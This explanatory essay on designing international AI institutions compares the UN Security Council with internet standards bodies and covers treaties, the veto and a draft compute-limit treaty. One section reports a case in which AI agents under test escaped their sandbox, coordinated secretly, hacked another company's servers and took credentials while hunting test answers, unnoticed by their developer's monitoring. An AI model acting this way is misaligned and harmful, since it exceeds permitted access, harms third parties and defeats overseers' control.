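# International institutions for AI threats modelled on the UN Security Council and on internet standards bodies

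## What is an international institution for AI meant to prevent, and what must it be able to do?

An international institution for AI would be a body through which states agree on limits for artificial intelligence and hold one another to them. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some concern superintelligence, a possible future AI that would far exceed humans at most cognitive tasks (the US government also uses the word for advanced AI in general, so its statements are easy to misread). In spring 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI called for a superintelligence counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial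 Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The UN Security Council and the internet's standards bodies have very different powers. The Security Council has fifteen members and is responsible for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. The internet's standards bodies cannot order anyone to do anything, but standards from two of them, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), are used worldwide. The IETF is an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's core protocols. It works by rough consensus, which means that a group must consider and answer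 objections but does not need unanimity or count votes. The IEEE's standards association issues Ethernet, Wi-Fi and other standards.

### Threats that cross borders

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies addressed the Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that, if managed poorly, "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to The Indian Express. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI created by the UN General Assembly, described a threat that no Council member could contain alone. The meeting came amid warnings that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape the control of the people who run them. National borders offer little protection against this because software can run on any server it can get into.

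Help with biological weapons is a different sort of danger, since a person does the harm and the AI supplies know-how they lacked. The Carnegie paper lists lower barriers to biological and nuclear weapons, along with weaker cybersecurity, among the concerns of policymakers and researchers, but this doesn't show how much AI helps. However much it helps, the danger crosses borders, because pathogens spread between countries and so do models that anyone can download. An AI-run cyberattack needs only a network connection to reach another country.

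A race to develop AI makes these problems worse. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and a government that imposes strict rules alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. The Carnegie paper predicts powerful incentives against global regulation because major powers and leading companies are competing for AI's economic and geopolitical rewards.

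Some experts find the talk of extinction overblown and a distraction from discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and market concentration, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. This dispute affects the choice of institution. A country can deal with a biased hiring tool on its own territory under its own law, so the case for anything like a Security Council would be weak if AI caused only harms of that kind.

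### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A model meant only for internal research caused most of the trouble that followed. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents were supposed to work offline and mostly separately, but they got around both restrictions and shared their findings on an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the unsolved 198. They then searched other companies' systems for answers. Between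 10 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took credentials from machines in four regions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later.

None of it improved the agents' scores. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the grading software to check how they had obtained it as well. Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were looking for test answers and were not trying to cause damage. That makes the case harder to handle under criminal law, because hacking statutes generally depend on a person's intent, and no person intended this.

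An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several such warnings. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June, and in the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

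American law could have settled part of the matter, because OpenAI is an American company and American authorities can investigate it, fine it and order it to change its methods. But the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, and Australia has no power to inspect a laboratory in California. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that comparable American tools came with too many restrictions for the job. Rules and company policies in one country therefore limited what a victim could use to defend itself.

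The larger difficulty is preventing the next breach. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The company has an obvious interest in presenting its accident as everybody's problem, and its forecast may be wrong. But if the forecast is roughly right, a strict American statute would still leave developers in other countries free to run the same kind of test with the same kind of model.

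### Five jobs

An institution that could have dealt with the breach, or prevented it, would have had to do five things.

An international institution for AI would have to decide whether a developer may run attack tests on a powerful model without outside approval, and what happens when a test goes wrong. It would also have to write technical rules, because "keep the model isolated" means little until somebody specifies how. Such rules are safety standards, which specify what a system or its developer must do to keep harm within limits. Most of what the IETF and IEEE produce is interoperability standards, which let separately built systems work together. The institution would also have to define when its rules apply. A common proposal is a compute threshold, under which a rule applies to training an AI system if the training uses more than a set amount of computation, counted in arithmetic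 operations (FLOP).

The institution must also be able to verify that states are keeping its rules, which means having others check. The METR and Redwood review suggests how far current practice falls short of this, since the outsiders came by invitation and examined one week. Enforcement means penalising a state or company for breaking a rule, with measures ranging from trade limits to force. The institution must also keep its members, because if a state with large data centres can leave, or never joins, risky work could move there.

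| Job | UN Security Council | IETF and IEEE |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Can bind all UN members, unless a permanent member uses its veto | Engineers agree on a text; no state has a duty to follow it |
| Write technical rules | Has no standing technical staff for AI | Their main business, though mostly for interoperability |
| Check | Has no AI inspectors; would have to create or borrow them | Do not inspect states; incompatible products tend to reveal themselves |
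| Enforce | Sanctions or force under Chapter VII | No sanctions; ignoring a standard can cost a company customers |
| Keep members in | Nearly every state belongs to the UN; the veto protects the five strongest positions | Participation is voluntary; compatibility is the reward |

The two models have nearly complementary strengths, which is why combining them looks attractive. But neither has much capacity for checking compliance that would carry over to AI, so any combination would have to get its inspectors from somewhere else.

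The Carnegie paper divides the work differently, into building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and providing collective security. Benefit-sharing has no row in the table, but it could plausibly help keep members in, particularly poorer states that have little say over the technology. The paper also doubts that any single body could do everything. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and acknowledges the drawbacks: gaps, duplicated effort, and states that choose whichever forum suits them.

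### Binding and enforced

A binding agreement is one that states have a legal duty to keep, whether or not anyone can enforce it. People often confuse legal duty with enforceability, and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, illustrates the difference. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

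Two years on, the treaty was not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, but signing mainly signals support. A state takes on the full obligations by ratifying the treaty, or formally consenting to be bound by it. To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty register (Dutch Treaty Database, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*) showed no other ratification by the end of June, and on 25 September Portfolio still described the EU's as the only one. Even if four more signatories had ratified in October, the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until 1 February 2027.

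Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Mujib Jimoh, the international lawyer whose work the Portfolio article draws on, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a legal instrument that for now works mostly as a signal.

If the treaty received the ratifications it still needs, it would be binding, but nobody could enforce it against a state that broke it. Each party would send a report to a Conference of the Parties within two years, and further reports periodically after that. The Conference could discuss the reports, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help parties reach a "friendly settlement" of disputes, but it could not send inspectors or impose penalties. Each party would appoint its own overseer, which must be independent, and any party could leave with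 a little over three months' notice.

Its scope also misses much of what the Security Council heard about in September. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Hugging Face breach began with an unreleased model that was being tested. A lawyer could argue that the exception applies because the agents obtained private data, but the general rule would probably exclude the breach.

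The treaty is also weak on companies. Every party must address the risks that private actors create, but each party chooses how. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies through its own AI Act, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect, though "exemption" is slightly too strong a word for this arrangement. The treaty's subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024), and its drafters were not trying to prevent catastrophes.

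It is odd that governments hesitate over such a mild instrument. Some of the delay is ordinary, because parliaments take time. Another reason, according to Portfolio, is that once the Conference starts work, its interpretations could become shared expectations that limit a government's options, while its competitors accept no similar limits. If that is right, leaving out penalties is not enough to persuade states to join.

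A rule can also be widely followed without being legally binding. No treaty obliges a manufacturer to follow the Wi-Fi standard, but a laptop that ignored it would fail to connect to most networks, and few people would buy it.

### Where the two models fall among seven

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models: scientific consensus-building, as in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; international joint research; and distribution of benefits or access.

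The Security Council fits best under enforcement, and also under emergency response, since it can meet and act in a crisis. The IETF and the IEEE belong mainly under norm-setting. The review's examples of norm-setting include two similar cases: ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management. They also include conferences of parties to treaties, so the Council of Europe's convention is closer in function to a standards body than to the Security Council, even though it is binding.

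The review covers only new institutions. It treats using or adapting existing ones, and relying on the effects of one country's law abroad, as separate approaches. A new body for AI modelled on the Security Council would be in scope, but a resolution on AI from the existing Council would not. The reviewers warn that states have recently tended to extend existing institutions rather than found new ones, and they leave open whether AI needs a hybrid institution with more than one mandate, like the IAEA.

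The European Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation in a resolution that passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. In the nuclear case, a treaty sets the rules, the IAEA checks compliance, and serious violations can go to the Security Council.

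## What could the UN Security Council do about AI with the powers it has?

The Security Council could get involved earlier with AI than it does in the nuclear case, where it comes in last. Under the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, the Council can declare something a threat, order every state to act against it and penalise those that refuse, all without a new treaty. It has already used this power to set general rules for all states on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Nothing in the Charter stops it from doing the same for AI, but the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, could each veto such rules.

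### From a finding to an order

Chapter VII starts with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council decides what counts as one, and no court regularly reviews its decision. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council is not above the law, but left it very wide discretion in deciding what is a threat to the peace.

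The Council has used that discretion to address threats very different from invading armies. In September 2014, in Resolution 2177, it determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. A virus has no government or intentions, so the resolution shows that the Council can identify a threat without an aggressor, and this precedent suits AI agents that escape from a test. But Resolution 2177 did not invoke Chapter VII. It mostly called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions, so it is a precedent for declaring that such a threat exists but not for ordering states to act on it. The Council handled COVID-19 less well. It did not pass a resolution until July 2020, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization.

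Once the Council has found a threat, it can order measures short of force under Article 41. The article's examples include interrupting trade and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". That is broad enough to cover a ban on selling AI chips to a state, or an order to cut a data centre's network links. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, it can resort to force under Article 42. It has no army, so in practice it authorises willing states to act.

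Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members must carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above their other treaties. If the Council banned chip exports, a state could not continue them on the ground that a trade agreement required it. The Council usually writes "decides" when it means to bind states and "calls upon" when it is asking. Its orders bind states, so a company normally has to obey only once its government has put the order into domestic law.

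Article 27(3) creates the veto. It also requires nine of the fifteen votes for a substantive decision, and by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI, but no such rule applies under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of running a dangerous AI project could therefore vote on whether that project was a threat to the peace.

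The Council could hire the AI expertise it lacks. Article 29 allows it to create subsidiary bodies, and it has used this power freely, setting up two criminal tribunals in the 1990s and a corps of weapons inspectors for Iraq. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but UN members can accept or reject these plans, and the Council has never produced a general system for regulating armaments. It is also unclear whether an AI model counts as an armament.

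The Hugging Face breach shows how the veto limits these powers. Any UN member may bring a dangerous situation to the Council, so Australia could have raised the OpenAI agent that got into its government website. The Council could then have found that escaping AI agents threaten the peace and ordered the United States to halt tests of such agents, but the United States could have vetoed both decisions.

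### Laws for every state

For most of its history, the Council gave orders about a particular conflict or country. That changed on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when it adopted Resolution 1373. The resolution named no country and had no end date. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them shelter, and report within 90 days to a committee of all fifteen Council members. It was the origin of what Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) calls the Council's counter-terrorism machinery.

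Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified when the Security Council made them binding on all states in 2001. In principle, the Security Council could do the same with parts of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has about as few ratifications as the financing treaty had then.

Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The existing treaties dealt mainly with states and left gaps for private traders. The resolution ordered all states to outlaw private dealings in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology.

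Critics of both resolutions objected that the Council is not a legislature. They argued that the Charter gave it emergency powers against particular dangers, and that general laws should come from treaties that each state can accept or refuse. When the Council legislates, fifteen governments make law for 193, and five of them can veto anything that would bind themselves. India and Pakistan both made versions of this objection in the debates over Resolution 1540, though Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

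Defenders answer that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", and a danger that is present everywhere is still a threat. States accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN, and treaties can be too slow when the danger can come through whichever state is last to sign. Defenders can also point out that every UN member filed a first report under Resolution 1373, and that the Council legislated again in 2014, this time about people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

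On legality alone, the defenders probably have the better case, since states have gone along with the practice for 25 years. Legitimacy is harder to establish, and it matters because a government that thinks outsiders imposed a law on it can easily file a report and pass the required statute, then not enforce it. Legitimacy would be especially hard to establish for AI rules, because many governments are proud of their AI companies, whereas none wanted to stand up for terrorists or nuclear smugglers.

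### An AI resolution copied from Resolution 1540

A Council member could draft a version of Resolution 1540 that covers AI instead of weapons. The preamble would declare the misuse or escape of highly capable AI systems a threat to international peace and security, and would invoke Chapter VII. The main clauses might look like this.

| Resolution 1540 | AI version | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1: give no support to non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction | Give no support to non-state actors seeking to use AI for such weapons or for major cyberattacks | Governments fund and buy from companies whose models others could misuse |
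| Clause 2: make those activities a crime | Make that use a crime, and also training above a compute threshold without a licence | States would have to agree on the threshold |
| Clause 3: secure materials, police borders, control exports | Secure trained models and large data centres, contain attack tests, control exports of chips and models | A published model crosses borders as a download |
| Clause 4: report to a committee of the Council | The same, with AI experts on the committee's staff | The committee reads reports and has no right to inspect |
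| Clause 5: leave existing arms treaties and agencies intact | Almost nothing to refer to | AI has no counterpart to the nuclear treaty or the IAEA |
| Clauses 6 and 7: draw up control lists, help states that lack expertise | List controlled chips and models, help states write their laws | The lists would go out of date quickly |

Clause 3 would matter most, because a duty to contain attack tests, unlike the criminal law in clause 2, doesn't depend on anyone's intent. It would have required the United States to set rules for OpenAI's test before it began, and to penalise the company if it ignored them. But Resolution 1540 requires only "appropriate effective" measures and lets each state decide what those are. Under an AI resolution with the same wording, one country could demand physically isolated computers while another accepted a promise from the developer.

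Clause 5 shows how much Resolution 1540 borrowed. Its drafters could define controlled materials by pointing to existing treaties and lists, and leave much of the technical checking to agencies such as the IAEA. Anyone drafting an AI resolution would have to write the definitions themselves or find an outside body to do it.

The definition of a non-state actor causes even more trouble. In Resolution 1540 it means a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition was written with smugglers and terrorists in mind, but private companies build most frontier AI. If the AI resolution kept it, a government could arguably exempt its own companies from clauses 1 and 2 by licensing them. If the drafters closed that gap, the resolution would cover the most valuable companies in the United States and China, and a veto would be much more likely.

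The permanent members' own programmes would not be covered either way. Resolution 1540 did not restrict their nuclear arsenals, because its main duties concern private actors. A similar resolution on AI would leave out military and intelligence systems, along with any government-run superintelligence project. That is tolerable for people who worry mainly about terrorists, but it omits the main danger for those who fear a race between governments.

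A permanent member could use its veto at several points, starting with adoption. The prospect of a veto would shape the text long before the vote. Export controls would be especially hard to draft because the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and a UN rule would have to either endorse those restrictions or conflict with them. If the resolution passed, the Council would need further decisions to name a state as a violator and impose sanctions on it, or to renew the committee, and each could be vetoed. The Council gave the original 1540 committee two years and has extended it several times, most recently to November 2032.

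A permanent member can also veto the repeal or amendment of an existing measure. The duties in Resolution 1540 have no expiry date, and repealing them would take another substantive vote. If an AI resolution set a compute threshold in the same way, one permanent member could keep it in force for years after it had stopped making sense. The drafters could leave the threshold to the committee, but Council committees of this kind normally work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block a decision.

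### Four meetings and no AI resolution

The presidency of the Council rotates monthly, and several governments have used their turn to put AI on the agenda. Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, as ThePrint reported in *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States followed in December 2024 with a meeting chaired by Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists 19 speeches in a little over two hours.

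Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a third meeting, planned by South Korea as the signature event of its September 2025 presidency, along with informal meetings on disinformation and on trustworthy AI. Speakers at the South Korean debate called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* saw some irony in a body whose permanent membership reflects 1945 taking on a technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. The point about membership is fair, but the one about speed is weaker, since the Council produced Resolution 1373 in seventeen days and can move quickly when the five permanent members want the same thing.

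France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four outsiders briefed the members: Amodei, Bengio, Delangue and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI.

Amodei wanted the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that he also asked for common standards for testing models, systems for evaluation and verification, and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Altman wanted shared standards for measuring capabilities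 and assessing risks, fast reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another. Altman also told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

Bengio asked for much more than the two executives. In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and again that it was safe to deploy. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to require liability insurance. Like the executives, he called for incident reporting, and he said the world first needs a common definition of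 an AI incident. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* summarised him as urging "binding international frameworks", but his own text refers only to "international agreements", which need not be binding.

Amodei's ban is the request closest to the Council's existing work, and much of it is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 obliges every state to make it a crime for private people to develop them. A new ban would add something only if it required AI developers to act, for instance by testing whether a model can help with a pathogen and blocking it from doing so. Even a resolution that mostly repeats existing law can fail. In April 2024, thirteen of the fifteen members voted for an American and Japanese draft against putting nuclear weapons in orbit,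 which a 1967 treaty already forbids, but Russia vetoed it.

Incident reporting may be the most achievable item. All three men asked for it, and Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both created committees that collect reports from states. An AI committee could set a deadline, say 72 hours, and circulate warnings to other governments. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own agents, so a reporting duty on OpenAI would not have warned Hugging Face sooner in July. Reports of the message board and the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May might have provided an earlier warning, if the definition of an incident was broad enough to include them.

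In the published accounts of the meeting, nobody asked the Council to invoke Chapter VII. The governments also wanted different things. 尚 and 谭 reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) that Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN, while a Russian diplomat wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to work by consensus. The Indian Express reported that China favoured more cooperation and the United States rejected a global regulatory scheme. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global principles and standards, but he promised to pursue this through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

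A Council debate creates no obligations, and the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution on AI after any of the four meetings. The closest it has come is a unanimous resolution, drafted by Greece, on the use of digital technologies to commit abuses against children in armed conflict (UA.News, *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children in conflicts*). That resolution builds on an existing child protection programme and does not set rules for AI developers. Weaker texts have also been hard to agree on. Global Issues reported that talks earlier in September 2026 on a presidential statement about terrorism, which ranks below a resolution, were tense, partly because of the statement's language on new technology.

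### What the General Assembly does instead

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, where each has one vote and none has a veto, but its resolutions on matters like AI are only recommendations. In August 2025 it created two bodies with similarly limited powers and confined both to non-military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has forty members who serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The UN General Assembly asked them for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare approaches. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) described the UN meetings of September 2025, which included an early session of the dialogue, as part of a major effort to assess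 AI and consider possible curbs on it.

Neither body can order anyone to do anything, but the panel could still be useful to the Council. If forty experts from different regions agreed that a certain kind of system was likely to escape control, a permanent member would find it more awkward to deny that there was a threat under Article 39. But the panel cannot compel a company to hand over test results, so its findings will depend on published research and whatever developers choose to share.

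States can disagree over AI in the Assembly even though nothing it adopts will be binding. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The text would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Russia wrote it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Some opponents may have objected more to the sponsors than to the text. The supporters were fewer than half of the UN's members. EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions and Kommersant 42.

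### Ways round the veto

The best-known route around a veto is Uniting for Peace, a resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking action on Korea. If a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter in an emergency session and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call such a session. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no veto applies.

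The Council used this route in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Within days, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not. For AI, the Assembly could recommend that states stop selling chips to a country whose laboratories ignored safety rules, which would make it politically easier for those states to stop. But Article 25 makes only the Council's decisions binding, so any state could lawfully keep selling. The route also works badly against a country that makes the scarce technology itself, because other states have less to withhold.

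Since April 2022, the General Assembly has also met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days, and the member that cast it can explain its decision there. This makes a veto slightly more embarrassing. But the Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and the prospect of a debate did not stop Russia from vetoing a draft resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit in 2024.

A less familiar option is to set up an inquiry by a procedural vote, which needs the support of any nine members. Article 29, which covers subsidiary bodies, appears under the Charter's heading "Procedure". In 1959 the Council voted ten to one to create a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against it and called the decision illegal, but the Council's president ruled that the vote was procedural, and the subcommittee went to work. Nine members could try the same with a committee on AI incidents,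 but the precedent is old and disputed, and permanent members have generally insisted that investigations are substantive. Even if this worked, the committee could not enter a laboratory or demand its records, and would depend on what governments and companies agreed to give it.

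## What would a new AI body with Security Council powers look like?

A more drastic way to avoid the veto is to create a new body without one. The United States proposed such a body for nuclear energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. Designers of AI institutions still face the same problem, because great powers have little reason to accept a rule that none of them can block.

### The Baruch Plan

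The plan grew out of a State Department study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits mainly to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. This monopoly was partly meant to make inspection easier, because inspectors who found a dangerous plant run by anyone else would not have to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

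Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, among them possessing a bomb and running a dangerous project without a licence. A Security Council veto could block these penalties, so he asked for an exception limited to atomic energy, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted to avoid delay because, once the authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one might produce a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

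The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram to Washington that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had. Baruch had offered to give up the American bombs once the control system was working, so his plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspection before the United States disarmed.

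On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains that the proposed authority would have stood outside the Security Council and decided by majority vote, and that the United States had the majority. The commission's vote on its report in December confirmed this majority, with ten members approving the report and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstaining.

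The Baruch Plan might well have failed even if it had kept the veto. Delegates privately criticised the removal of the veto as "unrealistic" from the start, according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted whether any agreement was possible or even desirable.

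There was also no lawful way to remove the veto without Soviet consent. Amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that would have approved the majority's plan. A separate treaty could set its own penalties, but it would bind only the states that joined it. Any new AI body would face the same limit. States accepted the Security Council's powers when they joined the UN, but an AI body would have to win that acceptance itself or rely on the Council.

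Terms reported during the 1946 talks suggested two ways of coping with this, and designs for AI use both. The authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, and a grave violation might entitle other states to act in self-defence (Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces the terms).

### A council of two

The most detailed of these designs is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until people know how to build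 superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could still use existing models.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. Scher and colleagues start with these two because of how quickly others could catch up. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but everyone else continued, the next developer might need a couple of years.

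At first the United States and China would be the only members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and decide by consensus. They would also fund the coalition's regular budget. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose rule changes, and either member could veto its decisions. The council could admit new members or invite other states to its debates. Apart from this, the other parties could only recommend amendments, while any amendment the two countries agreed on would take effect for everyone.

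### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. A French company training a model of this size in France would need approval from both. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

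Developers had already exceeded these limits when MIRI wrote them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

A second limit applies to hardware and is measured in H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft therefore does not restrict owners of sixteen or fewer. They could break the lower limit in a week without anyone noticing, but breaking the upper one would be impractical.

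Clusters larger than 16 H100 chips would have to be in declared, monitored facilities within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect university laboratories and companies but very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, but governments would update a chip register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Parties to the treaty could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to non-parties would normally be refused.

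Compute limits weaken over time because better methods let developers get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²³ in about two years and 10²² in a little over four, when anyone could train it without permission.

For this reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. A division of the technical body would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, which means that officials monitor it. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not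 advance general capabilities. That exception would be hard to apply, because many developers now build such applications on general-purpose models.

MIRI's researchers dislike the research limits in their plan and concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include them because the training limits would otherwise fail within a few years.

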